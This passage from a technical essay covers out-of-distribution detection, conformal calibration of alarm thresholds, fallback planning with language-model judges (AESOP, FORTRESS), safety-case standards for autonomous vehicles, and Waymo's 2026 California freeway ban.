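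Invariance training has had some success against changes in appearance. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), the success rate of a robot policy trained for domain-invariant features fell 12.5 points under visual shifts, while two models that did better without the shifts fell 37.6 and 52.3 points. A control trained on the same altered images by ordinary imitation did worse, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain. For driving, *OpenLongTail* (2026) instead generates training data from ordinary videos of rare events, and reports significantly more robust driving in closed-loop simulation.

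### What counts as an environment

Driving data rarely contains the separate environments that invariance methods need, because cities, weather and driving habits vary together. If a forecasting model trained in dry Moscow fails in rainy Tel Aviv, we can't tell whether the streets, the rain or the drivers are responsible. The *Shifts* data covers six locations, three seasons, three times of day and four kinds of weather, which makes 216 possible combinations. Some of them, such as snow in Tel Aviv, hardly ever occur.

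Other drivers also react to the vehicle. More cars may cut in when a cautious policy leaves larger gaps than a human would. If people drove during all the recordings, every training environment reflects human driving, but in deployment the policy replaces the human driver. A relationship can therefore be stable across every recorded city and still fail to hold once the policy is driving. Closed-loop simulation can reveal this if the simulated drivers react realistically.

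Some invariance assumptions remain reasonable. The same steering command has the same effect in any city if the speed, tires and road surface are the same, though the policy needs some way to detect ice. A solid obstacle in the lane calls for stopping or steering around it, whatever it looks like, a rule the *Fail2Drive* models violated. Designers can also safely require a policy to ignore differences such as the camera's tint. But rain lengthens stopping distances as well as changing the picture, so features that matched perfectly between wet and dry roads would remove a good reason to slow down.

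Matching features across cities is hard to justify because cities differ in their mix of maneuvers as well as in appearance. The link between a driver's past and future movements isn't stable either. A driver who approaches a junction in the same way may yield in one city but not in another, and whether they yield may also depend on what the automated vehicle does. Two of the *Fail2Drive* models collided more often when an ordinary car, rather than an emergency vehicle, took their right of way.

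Causal imitation assumes that the expert responds to the same causes in the same way everywhere. That is plausible for one driver if the recordings contain everything the driver reacted to. It is much less plausible for data pooled from many drivers, or when a driver slowed for a siren the sensors didn't record.

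## Turning an alarm into a safe action

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At the threshold used for FPR95, a detector accepts 95% of ordinary frames and flags the other 5%, or about 1,800 an hour. If one frame in 10,000 shows something novel, an hour contains about 3.6 such frames. A detector that catches half of them raises about 1.8 correct alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, it could flag only one ordinary frame in 20,000.

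### Filtering and calibration

A vehicle can't brake 1,800 times an hour, so the simplest remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms in different frames were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 90 hours. But false alarms tend to repeat from one frame to the next, as missed objects do. Suppose 5% of ordinary frames still cause alarms, but each alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The alarms then come in about 180 episodes an hour, and 118 of these last at least five frames. Waiting also delays the response, and a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 12 m between the first frame and the fifth.

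Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Suppose an engineer scores 99 ordinary inputs that weren't used in training, with higher scores for less familiar inputs, and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest score. The score of a new ordinary input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. The guarantee holds for any score and any distribution, as long as the 100 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It doesn't limit how many novel inputs the detector misses.

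*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) limits missed dangers by calibrating on examples of dangerous situations. With 19 examples, a system can raise an alarm whenever a new situation's danger score is at least as high as the lowest of the 19. It will miss a new danger at most 5% of the time, because the new danger has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all the examples. But the examples have to be exchangeable with the dangers to come, which is hard to justify for objects nobody has seen before.

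Frames from one drive are correlated, but each can still be exchangeable with calibration data from many other drives. The guarantee then holds for each frame, but the errors may cluster. In the extreme case, a 5% error rate could mean errors on every frame of one drive in 20 and none on the others. Luo and colleagues think this guarantee should satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. On two real driving datasets, they found little correlation between failures.

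A limit on the false-alarm rate per frame also allows many false alarms over a whole trip. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on complete runs instead, which limits the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this by smoothing the scores over time and taking the highest one in each run. The threshold is higher because it depends on the most unusual moment of each ordinary run, so the detector will probably miss more failures.

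Calibrating on whole runs doesn't help when conditions change after calibration, such as when a sensor drifts or a joint wears. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses total variation distance to bound how far the false-alarm rate can then rise above its guaranteed level. If the inputs are independent and the new one comes from a distribution at distance d from the calibration distribution, the increase is at most 2d − d². At d = 0.1, a 5% false-alarm rate could rise to at most 24%.

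Barber and colleagues also give recent data more weight, which helps when conditions drift gradually. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses weights in an anomaly detector. But a car that drives into its first snowstorm has no recent data from snow to weight. If the snow lasts, the threshold may rise until the alarms stop, whether or not the perception system works in snow.

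### Consequences for the whole system

Many alarms need no response. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot and its task. If a delivery drone fails to detect an unfamiliar species of bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it fails to detect a nearby tree, it may crash. A monitor that scores only the image can't reliably tell these cases apart, because the danger also depends on where the drone is going.

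A classifier can withhold its prediction after an alarm, but a drone in the air still has to do something. Landing at once could be worse than carrying on if there is a busy road below. An alarm is therefore useful only if it comes early enough to act on and the drone has somewhere safe to go. Cars have the same problem. At 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 52 m to stop, and every second of delay before braking adds 25 m.

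A robot can sometimes tolerate a single error but not a series of them. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose vision system was trained on daytime images and will make errors throughout a night flight. They leave open how to calculate the number of consecutive missed detections that will cause a failure. They also point out that a robot can reduce the risk through its own actions, for instance by avoiding aggressive maneuvers where it has little data.

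### A fast monitor and a slow judgment

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a complete system, AESOP, around these requirements. It is meant for a robot that already works well in ordinary conditions and has a few known fallbacks, such as landing in an empty field. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, an object detector describes observations from past trips in words, and a small language model turns each description into a vector, called an embedding.
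2. During operation, the system embeds a description of the current view and compares it with the stored ones. It raises an alarm if the closest matches are too dissimilar, using a threshold that 95% of the stored observations would pass.
3. The alarm starts a larger language model, which reads the description and either lets the robot carry on or picks a fallback.
4. Meanwhile, a planner keeps the fallbacks within reach.

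The second step is a nearest-neighbor detector that compares descriptions instead of image features.

The planner computes one trajectory to the goal and one to each available fallback, and it updates them at every time step. All of them have to begin with the same action, so the robot never takes a step that puts every fallback out of reach. The fallback trajectories also have to share their first K steps, where K is the longest that the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the robot follows these shared steps until the answer is due. In a drone simulation, K was 15 steps of 0.1 seconds. The drone averaged about 2.5 m/s, so it would cover less than 4 m while waiting.

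Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues prove that if such a plan exists at the start, the robot can always reach at least one fallback and will arrive at the chosen one within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the robot moves as predicted, that the language model answers in time, and that the fallback locations are safe. It doesn't cover whether the monitor raises the alarm or whether the language model chooses well.

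In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting a danger succeeded in 15%. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but the simulations didn't test whether the language model chose the right fallback.

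A separate test used written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies and chose a fallback for 10% of the harmless ones. If the fast monitor detected 95% of dangerous anomalies and the language model recognized 89% of those, the system would respond to about 85% of all dangerous anomalies.

Greater accuracy also took more time. On the drone's own computer, the object detector and the embedding model together took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-4, which ran in the cloud, took 18.9 seconds on average, during which a car at 25 m/s would travel 472 m. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, but in the air-taxi test it recognized only 82% of the dangers and called for a fallback for 28% of the harmless anomalies. In tests on a real drone, the system used GPT-3.5 and correctly ignored an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground. When another drone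 occupied the landing spot, the system diverted to a second one. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may offer a better balance of speed and accuracy.

Frequent false alarms would still be a problem. If each ordinary frame had an independent 5% chance of causing an alarm, a drone processing 10 frames a second would fly normally for about two seconds, on average, before the next false alarm. If it then waited 1.5 seconds for each verdict, it would spend about 43% of its time waiting.

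The false-alarm rate can also be much higher in a new place. In a driving simulator, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested a version of the monitor that used CLIP's image embeddings. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary scenes when the stored observations covered the same routes, but 57% when they came only from other routes, whose streets looked slightly different. The researchers report that changes in appearance didn't affect the text-based monitors. However, the main results for those monitors used the simulator's true list of objects, which a real car wouldn't have.

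### Later designs

AESOP can use only the fallbacks its designers provide, and its planner doesn't check the routes to them for unfamiliar dangers. A drone might therefore fly over a fire to reach an empty field. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limitations with FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before any alarm.

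While the drone flies normally, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera image, which takes about six seconds. A language model also lists kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes 4 to 16 seconds. The system then uses descriptions of safe scenes to calibrate a threshold for each kind of danger, so that it flags a place whose description is unusually close to that danger. For example, it can accept a ladder but flag a person on a ladder. After an alarm, the drone only has to check the places along its way, which takes 0.01 seconds per check, and plan a path, which takes about 1.3 seconds.

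Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. With the best embedding model, Qwen2, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and dangerous descriptions) was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for asking the language model o3-mini about each description. Two other embedding models scored 0.73 and 0.66. On descriptions of a boat's surroundings, Qwen2 scored 0.72, while another model scored 0.97. Choosing the right embedding model requires examples of danger, which designers usually lack. FORTRESS also assumes that dangers are stationary, which is unrealistic in traffic, and it relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm.

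Boats are an easier case because they can often stay where they are. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on 40 harbor scenes with hazards such as a fire, a person in the water, or the flag that warns of divers. Each model had to choose one of several numbered paths over open water or tell the boat to hold its position. For each scene, at least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable.

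The best model made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always keeping to starboard. With so few scenes, the margin of error is wide (52% to 80% for the model). Christensen and colleagues also chose it from 21 models and settings using the same scenes, which probably inflated its score. Most of the failures involved small cues, such as the diver flag. In five runs on the water, the system chose a maneuver and a person then took over by joystick. The researchers raised the alarms by hand, so these runs didn't test detection.

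For cars, *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a vision-language model to check the road once or twice a second and hand control to a fallback system if it finds a hazard. On clips for the British hazard-perception test, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards but also raised false alarms in 84 of 180 ordinary cases. It examined a new five-second stretch of video every two seconds, so the same false-alarm rate would produce 840 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row, but correlation between frames would make this less effective.

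They conclude that the system meets their target of 80% precision, meaning that at least 80% of alarms are real. That result comes from still photographs, 79% of which showed road damage, so even a system that flagged every photograph would have had 79% precision. On video, precision was 38%. The compressed model that met the target on photographs found only 11% of the hazards on video.

### Safety cases and standards

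Before a company deploys a vehicle, it has to show that the whole system, including the monitor and the fallback, is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by documented evidence. Hodge and colleagues describe how to build one for a system with learned components. Developers first define the operational design domain, such as certain roads in certain weather, and work out how each component could contribute to a hazard. From this they derive requirements for each component, and independent testers check whether it meets them.

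The safety case also has to hold after deployment, when conditions may change. Monitors, which can include an OOD detector, therefore check whether the safety case's assumptions remain true. Developers need a plan for how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact, and correct the underlying problem. An alarm that turns out to be harmless may still reveal a gap in the training data.

An OOD detector alone can't determine whether a car is within its operational design domain, because an input such as a rare traffic sign can differ from the training data while the car is within the domain's limits. Many of these limits are simpler to measure directly. For example, a car can compare its position with a map of permitted roads without computing an OOD score from its camera images.

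Several standards guide this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system can't handle the situation, which include most hazards from unfamiliar objects. Developers who follow it search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about and reduce the risk from those that remain. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety engineering to AI components, including their training data and their monitoring in use. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but doesn't require a particular technique such as OOD detection.

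A benchmark AUROC would be only a small part of the evidence for a safety case. To support the claim that a car will stop safely for an unfamiliar object in its lane, developers would need to show how often the car detects such objects at the threshold it actually uses, how far away they are when it detects them, and how long the response takes. They would also need evidence about the fallback, since a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind.

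A monitor's acceptable error rates depend on the consequences of each type of error. In a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262, Runwal and colleagues gave undetected hazards the strictest safety rating and false alarms a lower one. They required the monitor to catch at least 90% of hazards. On video, it caught 77%, and they conclude that it must not serve as the only safety layer.

### Waymo's record in 2026

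Incidents on public roads show how a complete system behaves. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Alphabet's Waymo driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). A separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco involved highway patrol vehicles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic.

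The department noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps taken after similar incidents on May 18. Its November 11 order covers both the deployment and driverless-testing permits and applies until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but its rides on city streets continued. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

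The department's stated reasons describe what the cars did, without identifying which part of their software failed. The incidents show that the whole system repeatedly took a dangerous action in one kind of situation, and that the corrections after May weren't enough. They aren't evidence that an OOD detector was missing or failed, since a car might enter a closure because it doesn't recognize the barriers, it trusts an outdated map, or its planner misjudges where it may drive. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

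Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet. Recalls show that a company has identified safety problems, but not how often those problems lead to harm.

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. This is substantial evidence about ordinary driving where Waymo operates, though the figure depends on how the company chose the human drivers for comparison.

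Such an average can hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and the cars cause injury crashes there at ten times the human rate. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, their overall reduction is still 81.9%. A count of injury crashes also leaves out events like the freeway incidents, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune.
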